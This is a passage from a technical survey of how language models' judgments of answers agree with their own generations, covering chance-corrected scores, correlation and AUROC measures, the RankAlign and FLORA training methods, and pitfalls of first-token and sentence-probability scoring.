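The scores for individual models are imprecise, too. Ten models and twelve tests make 120 combinations, so each score is based on an average of about 33 pairs. Correcting for chance on a yes-or-no test also doubles the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), because it stretches the range from 0.5–1 to 0–1. GPT-5's score of −0.05 has a standard error of 0.16, so its true value could easily be 0.2. Even a perfect 1.00 is uncertain, because a model with a true agreement rate of 95% would agree on all 33 pairs about 18% of the time. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is far too large to be sampling error, but many smaller gaps could be.

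### Scores below zero

A negative score means that the verdict contradicts the generation more often than guessing would. After Mistral Large wrote an invalid example of a concept, its verdict matched the generation only 28% of the time, a score of −0.44 after correcting for guessing.

The formula for independent errors shows how this can happen. (2g − 1)(2a − 1) is negative when a model does worse than 50% in one role and better than 50% in the other. If only 20% of Mistral's attempts were really invalid examples and its verdicts were 87% accurate, its score would be −0.44. But swapping the two numbers gives exactly the same score. Mistral could have written valid examples by mistake and recognized them, or written good invalid examples and misjudged them. (If both numbers were 20%, the score would be a respectable-looking 0.36.)

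The test with incomplete explanations has a negative average, and one of its published examples shows why the cause is hard to identify. GPT-5 had to diagnose a 13-year-old girl's knee pain while leaving a gap in its reasoning. It correctly answered osteochondritis dissecans, which is damage to the bone under a joint surface. It cited her age, her sports injury and where the knee was tender, but left out the X-ray finding in the question. When asked afterward whether the reasoning was incomplete, it said no, so the pair counts as inconsistent.

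Mancoridis and Hitzig treat this as a failure to detect a gap. Their prompts define reasoning as incomplete if an expert who read only that reasoning couldn't be sure of the answer. The test doesn't establish whether this explanation meets that definition, which is a medical question. GPT-5 may have missed the gap or failed to leave one that mattered. Models' explanations are usually meant to be complete, so the second failure wouldn't be very surprising.

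### When a habit of saying yes looks like consistency

Correcting for chance removes the advantage of guessing, but a model can still raise its score by agreeing with everything. In the ten yes-or-no tests of the 2026 suite, "yes" is always the consistent verdict, so a model that ignored the content and said yes 80% of the time would score 0.6, close to the actual average for several of the tests.

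Switching to a different correction afterward can't fix this. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, uses the same formula but estimates chance from how often each answer occurs. If the consistent verdict is always "yes" and the model says yes 80% of the time, the chance level is also 80% and the corrected score is 0. The score would also be 0 for a model that judged each case carefully and so said yes 95% of the time. Telling the two models apart requires cases in which a consistent model should say no, and the data contain none.

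The negative scores don't rule out this problem, which Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge. A model could lean toward yes on most tests and still say no when asked whether its own reasoning is incomplete.

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

This matters for the link mentioned earlier between higher consistency and more medical mistakes. The evidence is a set of 215 confirmed mistakes in simulated conversations between patients and AI doctors. In one, a patient with heart disease described chest tightness and asked if it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and listed warning signs that would require emergency care. Clinicians counted this as a mistake because the urgent advice should have come first.

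Mancoridis and Hitzig selected 49 medical concepts, such as seizure management and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they calculated what share of the mistakes related to that concept the model reproduced. A mistake related to three concepts counted as one third of a mistake for each, so that no mistake counted more than once in total. They tested whether this share was associated with the model's corrected agreement on the same concept, after adjusting for the model's accuracy on medical exam questions.

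Across 440 model-concept pairs, a higher consistency score was associated with a higher chance of a mistake. The coefficient was 1.116 in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a mistake divided by the probability of no mistake). For a pair with a 30% chance of a mistake, raising the consistency score by one standard deviation (0.21 in this sample) raises the predicted chance to about 35%.

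How certain this link is depends on which observations count as independent. If the 49 concepts do, the p-value, which is the probability of a link at least this strong if there were none, is below one in a million. But results from the same model also resemble each other. Two-way clustering, which allows for similarity within both models and concepts, raises the p-value to 0.036. Even that may be too low, because the method is less reliable with few clusters and there were probably only nine models. One appendix lists ten, but the researchers had to drop Gemini 3 Pro Preview when Google discontinued access, and the total of 440 results is one short of what nine models and 49 concepts would give.

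When the researchers compared concepts only within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so the link comes from differences between models.

However, not finding a link within models is only weak evidence that none exists. The published spread of the scores is consistent with one run of each test per model and concept, which would make each consistency score an average of only about twelve outcomes. Half of the mistake rates are also based on the equivalent of 1.67 mistakes or fewer. Noise from such small counts tends to hide a real relationship. The 95% interval for the within-model coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible.

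The link between models also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value with two-way clustering rises to 0.236. Dropping any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, but only to between 0.056 and 0.081.

Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this test resembles the clinical mistakes, many of which are omissions. The resemblance suggests an explanation other than consistency itself. A model that tends to leave things out could easily write an incomplete explanation and then correctly call it incomplete, so it would score well. It would also omit telling patients when to call an ambulance. A tendency to agree could have a similar effect, since a model with that tendency approves its own output and may also agree with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is just anxiety. Nobody has tested either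 explanation, but both fit a pattern that appears between models and not within them.

Given these results, someone choosing between these models for medical use shouldn't assume that the more consistent one will make fewer mistakes. The study doesn't show that training a model to be more consistent would make it more dangerous, because the researchers only observed existing models. It also doesn't measure the models' overall error rates, since it covers only one collection of known mistakes.

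### Agreement between rankings

Some researchers use "consistency" to describe whether, across models, those that write the best answers are also the best judges. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) measured this for 15 models in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*.

One study ranked models as writers and as judges, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for good answers. The writing ranking was based on how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The judging ranking was based on how well each model's choices between pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's kappa. The study compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult and mostly technical requests, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval, a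 set of 805 requests that are more open-ended.

Models can often contradict themselves even when these correlations are high. Suppose three models are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, both when answering and when judging. The two rankings match perfectly, so the correlation is 1. But if their errors are independent, the models agree with their own answers only 52%, 58% and 68% of the time. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish their measure, which requires better writers to be better judges, from one that requires any single model to agree with itself.

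The result also depends on which cases are included and which model serves as the standard. GPT-4o often changed its preference when the two answers swapped places, and the researchers removed those cases (50.7% on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval) before testing the other models as judges. With all cases included, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743. They were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o as the standard, which makes sense, since no judge can reliably match random preferences.

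Using one model as the standard for both rankings may also raise the correlation. A model whose preferences resemble GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o prefers and also make the same choices as GPT-4o when judging. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this favoritism toward similar models when they turned their judging test into a benchmark for 23 models. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second when GPT-4o's preferences were the answer key, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's preferences were used.

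Still, the benchmark's rankings correlated at 0.856 and 0.885 with a ranking based on human votes, so shared taste can't be the whole explanation. Stronger models probably tend to be better at both judging and answering. But the two abilities don't have to go together, and Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's rank by training it as a judge, without making its own answers much better.

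## How to score agreement with probabilities

GV-consistency tests only the answer the model wrote to each question. A model that answers "What's an example of a noble gas?" with helium and then accepts helium is scored as consistent, even if it would reject neon and accept oxygen. Those other verdicts matter when the model grades answers that someone else wrote, and also when it grades its own, because it might write neon on the next run.

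With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can test all these answers at once. The researcher lists correct and incorrect *candidates*, none of which the model has to write itself. For each candidate, the researcher records the probability that the model writes it in reply to the generator query and the probability that the model says "Yes" to it in reply to the validator query.

### Log-odds, correlation and AUROC

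Here are invented numbers for four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Generator log-odds | Probability of "Yes" | Validator log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helium | 50% | 0.0 | 99% | 4.6 |
| Neon | 20% | −1.4 | 98% | 3.9 |
| Xenon | 2% | −3.9 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Oxygen | 3% | −3.5 | 10% | −2.2 |

The *log-odds* of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With natural logarithms, they are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. They spread out probabilities near 0 or 1. Going from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it is as big a step as going from 50% to 91%.

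*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is the generator log-odds, y is the validator log-odds, and a bar marks an average, then

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A candidate raises the numerator if its two scores are both above average or both below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. For the four candidates it is 0.65. Xenon lowers it because the model is unlikely to write xenon but gives it a high probability of being correct.

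Correlation does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If every validator log-odds in the table fell by 5, the model would answer "No" to all four candidates, including helium, the one it is most likely to generate. Its GV-consistency would drop to 0, but the correlation would still be 0.65.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has three correct answers and one incorrect answer, which makes three pairs. Helium and neon have higher generator scores than oxygen, but xenon has a lower one, so the generator's AUROC is 2/3. All three correct answers have higher validator scores than oxygen, so the validator's AUROC is 1. Unlike correlation, AUROC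 requires knowing which answers are correct, and it measures the accuracy of one set of scores rather than the agreement between two.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the two sets of scores differing. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, such as "BMW" and "Stellantis", which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them got only three pairs right, because "BMW" got 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking them by its probability of judging them "True" got five right and tied on a sixth. Judging scores also ranked answers more accurately than writing scores in all 12 combinations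 of model and question type they tested.

### RankAlign's measure

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used correlation to measure agreement between generating and judging. For a question about z and a candidate answer, they calculate two scores:

- The validator score is the log of the total probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "No", counting variants such as "yes" with a small letter.
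- The generator score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the generator query.

Using only the first token makes long and short answers easier to compare but discards information. "New York" and "New Delhi" would probably get the same generator score for any question because both begin with "New", but their validator scores could be very different. The researchers still found the first token highly informative in most cases.

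Two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, show disagreements in opposite directions. When asked whether poodles are mammals, the model assigns a higher probability to "Yes" than to "No". But "mammal" is an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", and the poodle example ranks only 554th among all the examples by generator score. When asked whether olives are fruit, the model answers "No", even though "fruit" is the most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of".

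These are Gemma-2-2B's correlations before any extra training, multiplied by 100:

| Task | All candidates | Correct only | Incorrect only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category membership (is a poodle a mammal?) | 76.4 | 54.8 | 45.1 |
| Word substitution (does this synonym fit here?) | 58.4 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| LAMBADA (what is the last word of this passage?) | none | 6.1 | none |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | none | 19.4 | none |

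The last two tasks have no incorrect candidates. The figures also depend on the exact wording of the prompts.

The separate columns are needed because a model that is merely accurate in both roles will have a high overall correlation. Suppose all correct answers score either 3 or 5 in each role, all incorrect ones score −3 or −5, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. The overall correlation is then 0.94, even though the correlation within each group is 0. Gemma's correlation drops by at least 20 points when the comparison stays within one group, so much of the 76.4 reflects an ability to tell right from wrong in both roles. The within-group correlations are a harder test because they measure whether the model's degree of confidence carries over from one role to the other.

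### How 90.8% acceptance can go with a correlation of 6.1

On LAMBADA, Gemma-2-2B accepted 90.8% of the correct words, but its generator and validator scores were almost unrelated. Both can be true because the acceptance rate depends only on whether each validator score is above 0, while the correlation depends on whether words the model is more likely to write get higher validator scores. For example, if the probability of "Yes" varied between 60% and 95% with no relation to the generator scores, the model would accept every word and the correlation would be close to 0.

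The absence of incorrect words also contributes to the low correlation of 6.1, because it removes the contrast that raises the overall correlation on the other tasks. The 6.1 should therefore be compared with the correct-only figures of 54.8 and 32.8 rather than the overall figures of 76.4 and 58.4, though it is still much lower than either correct-only figure.

The 90.8% is also weak evidence of good judgment, because the test has no incorrect words and so can't show whether the model tends to say "Yes" regardless of the word. The validator query encouraged that tendency by beginning with one worked example whose answer was "Yes".

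The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version of Li and colleagues' method to train Gemma-2-2B on examples where its generator and validator scores already agreed. On word substitution, GV-consistency rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, but the correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0. The model had learned to accept its top answers, but its generator and validator scores for the other candidates were no better aligned than before.

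Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, had a correlation of 78.5 on category membership but a GV-consistency of only 5.0%. It may have leaned toward "No" on everything, which would not affect the correlation. Or it may have correctly rejected its own top answers because they were bad, since the listed correct answers usually came far down its ranking. These two scores can't distinguish between these very different failings.

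### Why the two scores shouldn't match exactly

Even a coherent speaker's generator and validator scores wouldn't correlate perfectly. Suppose someone asks what can happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same event, so a speaker who knows this should accept both with equal confidence. But the same speaker will say "heart attack" far more often, because it's the ordinary phrase. The two answers therefore get very different generator scores but similar validator scores, even though the speaker's beliefs are consistent.

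The noble-gas question creates the same problem without synonyms. The model should answer a confident "Yes" for each of the seven noble gases. But when it writes an answer, the seven share a total probability of 100%, so they can't average more than about 14% each. A similar problem arises with "A poodle is a kind of", because "dog" is the natural completion and even a person who is certain that poodles are mammals would rarely say "mammal" there.

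Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the first version of this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

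Phrases with the same meaning often aren't fully interchangeable. "Myocardial infarction" suggests a medical setting, and a model that predicts text should take that into account. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give two paraphrases more similar probabilities than it gives to translations of either one.

How much this competition matters depends on the task. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated a limit on its effect for multiple-choice questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 55% and "puddle" 35%, only 10% is left for every other phrase. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be 45%, still less than "whirlpool bath". With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition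 could have changed the choices of instruction-tuned models in at most 5% of cases. An open question like the one about noble gases shows the model no options, so much more probability can go to unlisted phrases.

More recent work shows that wording still affects scores when the prompt doesn't list the options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them. When the researchers scored answers by probability, the English model did 5.3 points better on a set of easy science questions, but the two models were almost equally accurate (33.1% and 33.2%) when they wrote their own answers.

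Janeiro and colleagues also replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase, which raised accuracy by about 8 points in models of this size. Some of that gain is an artifact, because any option scores better when it gets the most probable of several phrasings. Replacing only the incorrect options in the same way lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Replacing every option is fairer, and it reduced the gap between the matched models to less than 1 point.

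### What a coherent speaker's scores would look like

If raw generator scores shouldn't match validator scores, we need a formula for how the two should relate. FLORA, a training method from the 2026 work on validator-to-generator alignment, starts from such a formula. It can be derived with some algebra from the ideal agent described earlier, which comes from the same work.

1. The agent isn't sure which answers to question x are valid. Let **v** be one complete possibility, a list that marks every answer as valid or invalid. The agent gives each such list a probability p(**v** | x).
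2. When the agent judges answer y, its probability of saying "valid" is the total probability of the lists that mark y as valid. Call this p_V.
3. When asked for a correct answer, the agent draws a list according to its beliefs and then picks an answer that the list marks as valid. Let a be the average chance that it picks y, over the lists on which y is valid. Since it never picks y from the other lists, its overall probability of writing y is p_G = p_V × a.
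4. When asked for a *wrong* answer, the agent draws a list and picks an answer that the list marks as invalid. Let b be the average chance that it picks y, over the lists on which y is invalid. The overall probability is p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × b.
5. Dividing the third step by the fourth and rearranging gives

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the validator's odds. Taking logarithms gives

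validator log-odds = log p_G − log p_G′ + log r

The validator score should track how much more likely the model is to write the answer when asked for a right one than when asked for a wrong one. The derivation requires that the model is not completely certain that the answer is right or wrong, since that would mean dividing by zero.

Taking the ratio corrects for how rare a phrase is. Suppose the agent writes "heart attack" 60% of the time when asked for a correct answer and 0.6% of the time when asked for a wrong one, while it writes "myocardial infarction" 1% and 0.01% of the time. Both ratios are 100, so with r = 1, the agent should accept each phrase with a probability of about 99%.

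It also resolves the apparent incoherence in the noble-gas table. Suppose that when asked for something that is *not* a noble gas, the model writes helium 0.5% of the time, neon 0.4%, xenon 0.1% and oxygen 27%. The ratios are then 100, 50, 20 and 0.11, which match the validator's odds almost exactly. The correlation rises from 0.65 to nearly 1, and xenon moves above oxygen.

### The assumption about r

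FLORA assumes that r is close to 1 and so ignores it. This means that the agent is about as likely to mention a given answer when it is valid and the agent is asked for a right answer as when it is invalid and the agent is asked for a wrong one. The assumption is plausible if the agent's choice depends mostly on how common the phrase is, since a common phrase comes to mind easily in both cases.

Nobody can check this directly. Calculating r means averaging over every combination of valid and invalid answers, and each additional candidate answer doubles the number of combinations. With 30 candidates, there are more than a billion. A language model's output also doesn't show what the model would write if its beliefs matched one particular combination. FLORA acknowledges that r is intractable to estimate even on relatively simple examples.

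The ratio r may not be near 1. Seven of the 118 elements are noble gases and 111 aren't. Suppose an agent picks evenly among the elements that fit a request. Asked for a noble gas, it would name a given one with probability 1/7. If that element were not a noble gas and the agent were asked for an element that isn't one, it would name it with probability of about 1/112. That makes r about 1/16.

If r is about the same for every answer to a question, log r adds about the same constant to every score, and the correlation within that question hardly changes. An r that varies between answers would be a serious problem. For example, a model asked for a wrong answer might produce tempting mistakes more often than obvious ones, and the correction would then penalize some candidates more than others for reasons unrelated to their validity.

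### What the correction does without training

There are two ways to apply this *frequency correction*. One follows the formula and subtracts log p_G′, which comes from a prompt that asks for a wrong answer. The other subtracts log P(y), the log-probability of the answer's text without the question. This unconditional correction follows the derivation less closely, but it doesn't depend on how well the model produces wrong answers when asked. It closely resembles Holtzman and colleagues' method for multiple-choice questions. For example, they divided the probability of "it was 3am" after "The bar closed because" by its probability after "because" alone.

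FLORA tested both corrections on models before training them. The tasks were IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), HumanEval (short Python programs) and naming members of a category. FLORA calculated each score separately for every prompt and then averaged, so its results aren't comparable with RankAlign's, which pool all the questions.

| Task | Measure | No correction | Unconditional | Wrong-answer prompt |
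| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Correlation | 16.3 | 44.0 | 25.3 |
| | Generator AUROC | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval | Correlation | 34.1 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| | Generator AUROC | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Category members | Correlation | 31.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| | Generator AUROC | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |

On HumanEval, the unconditional correction lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4. The standard errors are 2.2 and 3.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This result contradicts the claim in the discussion that both corrections improve both measures on all three tasks.

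The AUROC on HumanEval rose at the same time, which is possible because AUROC depends only on whether correct programs outscore incorrect ones. Correlation also depends on the distances between scores and on the order within each group. The probability of a program's text without the problem varies for many reasons, such as the text's length, so subtracting it may have added variation that the validator scores don't share.

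Still, the correction helps a lot on some prompts, such as the IFEval request mentioned earlier for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. On that prompt, Gemma-2-9b's uncorrected generator scores were worse than guessing at separating right from wrong responses (an AUROC of 43.1), and their correlation with the validator scores was −0.24. The unconditional correction raised the AUROC to 85.3 and the correlation to 0.64, so some of the apparent disagreement came from the scoring rather than the model.

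Length probably explains part of this. The probability of a full response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to get lower scores even when they are right. A correct email, for example, has to be long enough to fit ten placeholders. The unconditional term is computed over the same tokens, so it also falls with length, and subtracting it removes much of the penalty.

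The same kind of correction has had mixed results on multiple-choice questions. Holtzman and colleagues found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction generally hurt models that do better when the prompt shows the options. They also note that it can penalize an answer for being the right answer to many other questions. In the comparison by Janeiro and colleagues, the correction reduced the gap between the English and Spanish models only slightly, from 5.3 points to 4.4.

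### Raising the correlation while the answers get worse

RankAlign is also a training method. It takes two question-answer pairs where the generator score clearly favors one, and trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for that one. This adjusts the model's verdicts to fit its generations, even when those are wrong. Across models and tasks, the training raised correlations by an average of 31.8 points.

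On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, but its answers got much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues measured them by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking. It fell from 52.8 to 9.6 (again multiplied by 100). A model would score 50 if the correct answer always came second, and 10 if it always came tenth. The share of correct answers the model accepted also fell, from 63.7% to 39.8%.

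The training was supposed to change only the verdicts, but the same network produces the generations, so adjusting one can damage the other. Agreement can improve without this damage. When the researchers added a term that compares the model with its original version, the correlation reached 67.5 and the reciprocal rank was 45.4. But the same term made Llama-3.2-3B's answers worse. On category membership, the original method raised Gemma's correlation from 76.4 to 94.2 and slightly improved its answers.

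Training can also improve the correlation while making the verdicts worse. After training on TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B had a correlation of 65.4, up from 19.3, and its answers were nearly as good as before. But the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 64.3% to zero. As in the noble-gas example, the scores shifted so that their order improved but every verdict was "No".

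FLORA trains in the other direction. It adjusts the corrected generator scores to fit the verdicts, and it only compares answers to the same prompt. On IFEval, Gemma-2-9b's correlation rose from 35.5 to 62.8 and its generator AUROC from 78.2 to 85.1. On HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b's correlation rose from 22.4 to 76.3 and its AUROC from 72.9 to 94.2. The unconditional correction had lowered the starting correlation to 22.4, so the 38.5 from the wrong-answer prompt would be a fairer baseline. On category members, FLORA did no better than RankAlign. Validator accuracy improved on IFEval and HumanEval and fell by one to three points on category members, which is within the margin of error.

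The HumanEval gains have another possible explanation. To make correct programs look unusual, FLORA's developers put all their variable names in capital letters and left the incorrect programs unchanged. The generator could therefore have learned to prefer capitals instead of working code. Testing the trained model on correct and incorrect programs in the same style would show which it learned.

FLORA also evaluates the model on fixed lists of candidates, many of which the model is unlikely to write. It shows that the trained model ranks those candidates better, but doesn't test whether the model's own top answer improves.

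## How the answer format changes the result: multiple choice, yes or no, and free text

Most of the verdicts so far were "Yes" or "No", or a choice between two options. A researcher could also ask for a rating or a written critique, and the verdict may change with the format even if the model and the text stay the same. Suppose a model has drafted a reference letter that leaves out how often the employee was late, and the criterion is honesty.

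| Format | What the model has to do | What guessing scores | What happens to "it depends" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no: "Is this letter honest?" | Apply an absolute standard | 50%, if "yes" and "no" are equally often the consistent verdict | It fits neither answer |
| Choice: "Which letter is more honest, A or B?" | Compare two texts | 50% with two options, 25% with four | It usually disappears, because one letter can be more honest in any case |
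| Rating: "How honest is this letter, from 1 to 5?" | Place the letter on a scale | Depends on the cut-off | It may turn into a 3 |
| Critique: "Assess the honesty of this letter." | Decide what matters and explain it | Depends on the coding rules | The model can say it, but the coding needs a category for it |

To score agreement from a 1-to-5 rating, you first have to decide which ratings count as approval. If 4 and 5 count, a model that picks numbers evenly at random approves 40% of letters. If 3 counts too, it approves 60%. Random guessing still scores 50% on agreement with either cut-off if approval is the consistent verdict exactly half of the time. A 3 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the letter is average, that its honesty depends on the job, or that the model can't tell.

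A free-text critique lets the model say the most, but asking for one may prompt it to find fault. A model that would have answered "Yes" to a yes-or-no question might list three weaknesses, and someone then has to decide whether they amount to a rejection. Asking the model to end with "acceptable" or "not acceptable" removes most of the need for interpretation.

The model can also refuse to judge the letter. A refusal is easy to see in a written reply, but a researcher can miss it by comparing only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", since one is always higher.

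### The first token or the written text

A researcher can read a model's multiple-choice answer in two ways. One is to let the model write its reply and find the chosen option in the text. The other is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its reply, and take the most probable letter. The first-token method takes little compute and always returns an answer, even if the model would have written something else.

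Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that using first-token probabilities to identify a model's answer can go wrong. A reply such as "I believe the answer is A" doesn't start with an option letter, so the letters' probabilities at the first token are weak evidence of the model's choice. The reply "A possible answer could be C" starts with the word "A", which can be mistaken for option A even though the model's answer is C.

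Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two readings differ in six chat models, which are now several generations old. These are the results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the prompt told the model to give only a single letter:

| Model | Readings differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
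| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Accuracies can be similar even when many individual answers differ. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies are less than one point apart, but about one answer in seven is different. These differences affect GV-consistency because it depends on individual pairs. If the first token gives a different verdict from the text in 15% of pairs, a model whose written verdicts always match its generations would score only 85% on first-token verdicts.

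Newer models can still produce this error. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates how confident a model is in its answers. One of its default methods shows the model a question and the model's answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". But the prompt labels the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", so a model that follows the format starts with the label rather than "True". On MMLU, the quoted question also includes its own request for a letter, and the models often started answering it again instead of judging the answer.

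As a result, the three Qwen3 models tested gave almost no probability to either "True" or "False". On a typical MMLU question, the two words together got about one eight-billionth of the probability or less. The library still returned a score, but it was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-4B scored 0.185 on TriviaQA, which, taken at face value, would mean that the model systematically preferred its wrong answers.

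Guo and colleagues got much better verdicts from the models by starting the reply with "The possible answer is (" and comparing "A" with "B" as the next token. The AUROC rose to 0.632 on MMLU and 0.868 on TriviaQA. Comparing "True" with "False" at the original position worked about as well. But this shortcut isn't always reliable. In another of their tests, where the models had to predict how many of 100 readers would answer a question correctly, comparing only the permitted numbers gave an average of 0.493, no better than guessing. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.615.

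Rating scales have a further problem because some models split " 4" into a space and a digit, so every rating from 1 to 5 can begin with the same token. When Guo and colleagues added a space before each number for a prompt from G-Eval, a method for rating texts with a language model, each of the seven models they tested gave every text the same first-token score.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the total probability of the permitted answers, letting the model keep generating to show what it would have written, and confirming that the options start with different tokens. Rodriguez and colleagues ran a similar check for RankAlign and found that most of the probability went to variants of "Yes" and "No", so this error is unlikely to explain its low correlations.

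Many commercial models provide only the text of an answer, not the token probabilities. When *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, compared answers read from the text with answers read from the probabilities, GPT-4o provided probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and o3-mini provided none.

### Asking for a judgment or reading it from sentence probabilities

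A researcher can also infer a model's judgment without asking for it. For example, to infer whether the model judges "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" to be better English, the researcher can compute the probability of each whole sentence and count the more probable one as the model's preference.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences tests a model's grammar only if the sentences say nearly the same thing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. A grammatical sentence about an unusual event can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a common event. Changing a single word, such as "has" to "have", keeps the message almost the same.

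Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with measuring its probabilities directly. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Probabilities nearly always gave the most accurate results. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a grammar rule even if it fails to answer a question about it.

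In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on 1,048 sentence pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were more accurate when scored by probabilities, but larger ones were more accurate when asked.

Agreement between the two methods, measured by Cohen's kappa, was low (about 0.25), but they could still have given the same answer most of the time. As in the earlier example of independent errors, two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. If kappa was calculated on right and wrong answers, which seems likely here, a value of 0.25 would mean 86.5% agreement, although most of each method's errors would fall on sentences the other method got right.

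Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random initialization. They found no such advantage. So when a model's answer about grammar conflicts with its probabilities, there is little reason to think that the answer misreports probabilities the model had accessed. This evidence is limited, because failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none.

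*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compared sentence probabilities, a choice between two sentences, and yes-or-no questions about single sentences. The 282 items tested whether 17 models understand emphasis. For example, in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" isn't. Probabilities did better than guessing for every model and were the best method for small ones. However, the highest score, 95.3%, came from Gemma 4 31B choosing between two sentences, and several larger models scored much higher with this method than with probabilities.

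Pasternak attributes this to models rarely using capitals or bold type for emphasis unless asked. Both sentences are therefore unlikely outputs, so the difference between their probabilities is a noisy measure. A model that has to choose between them only needs to read the emphasis. To test this explanation, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#swam#:$", which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but less when the models chose between the sentences. Choosing was significantly more accurate than comparing probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

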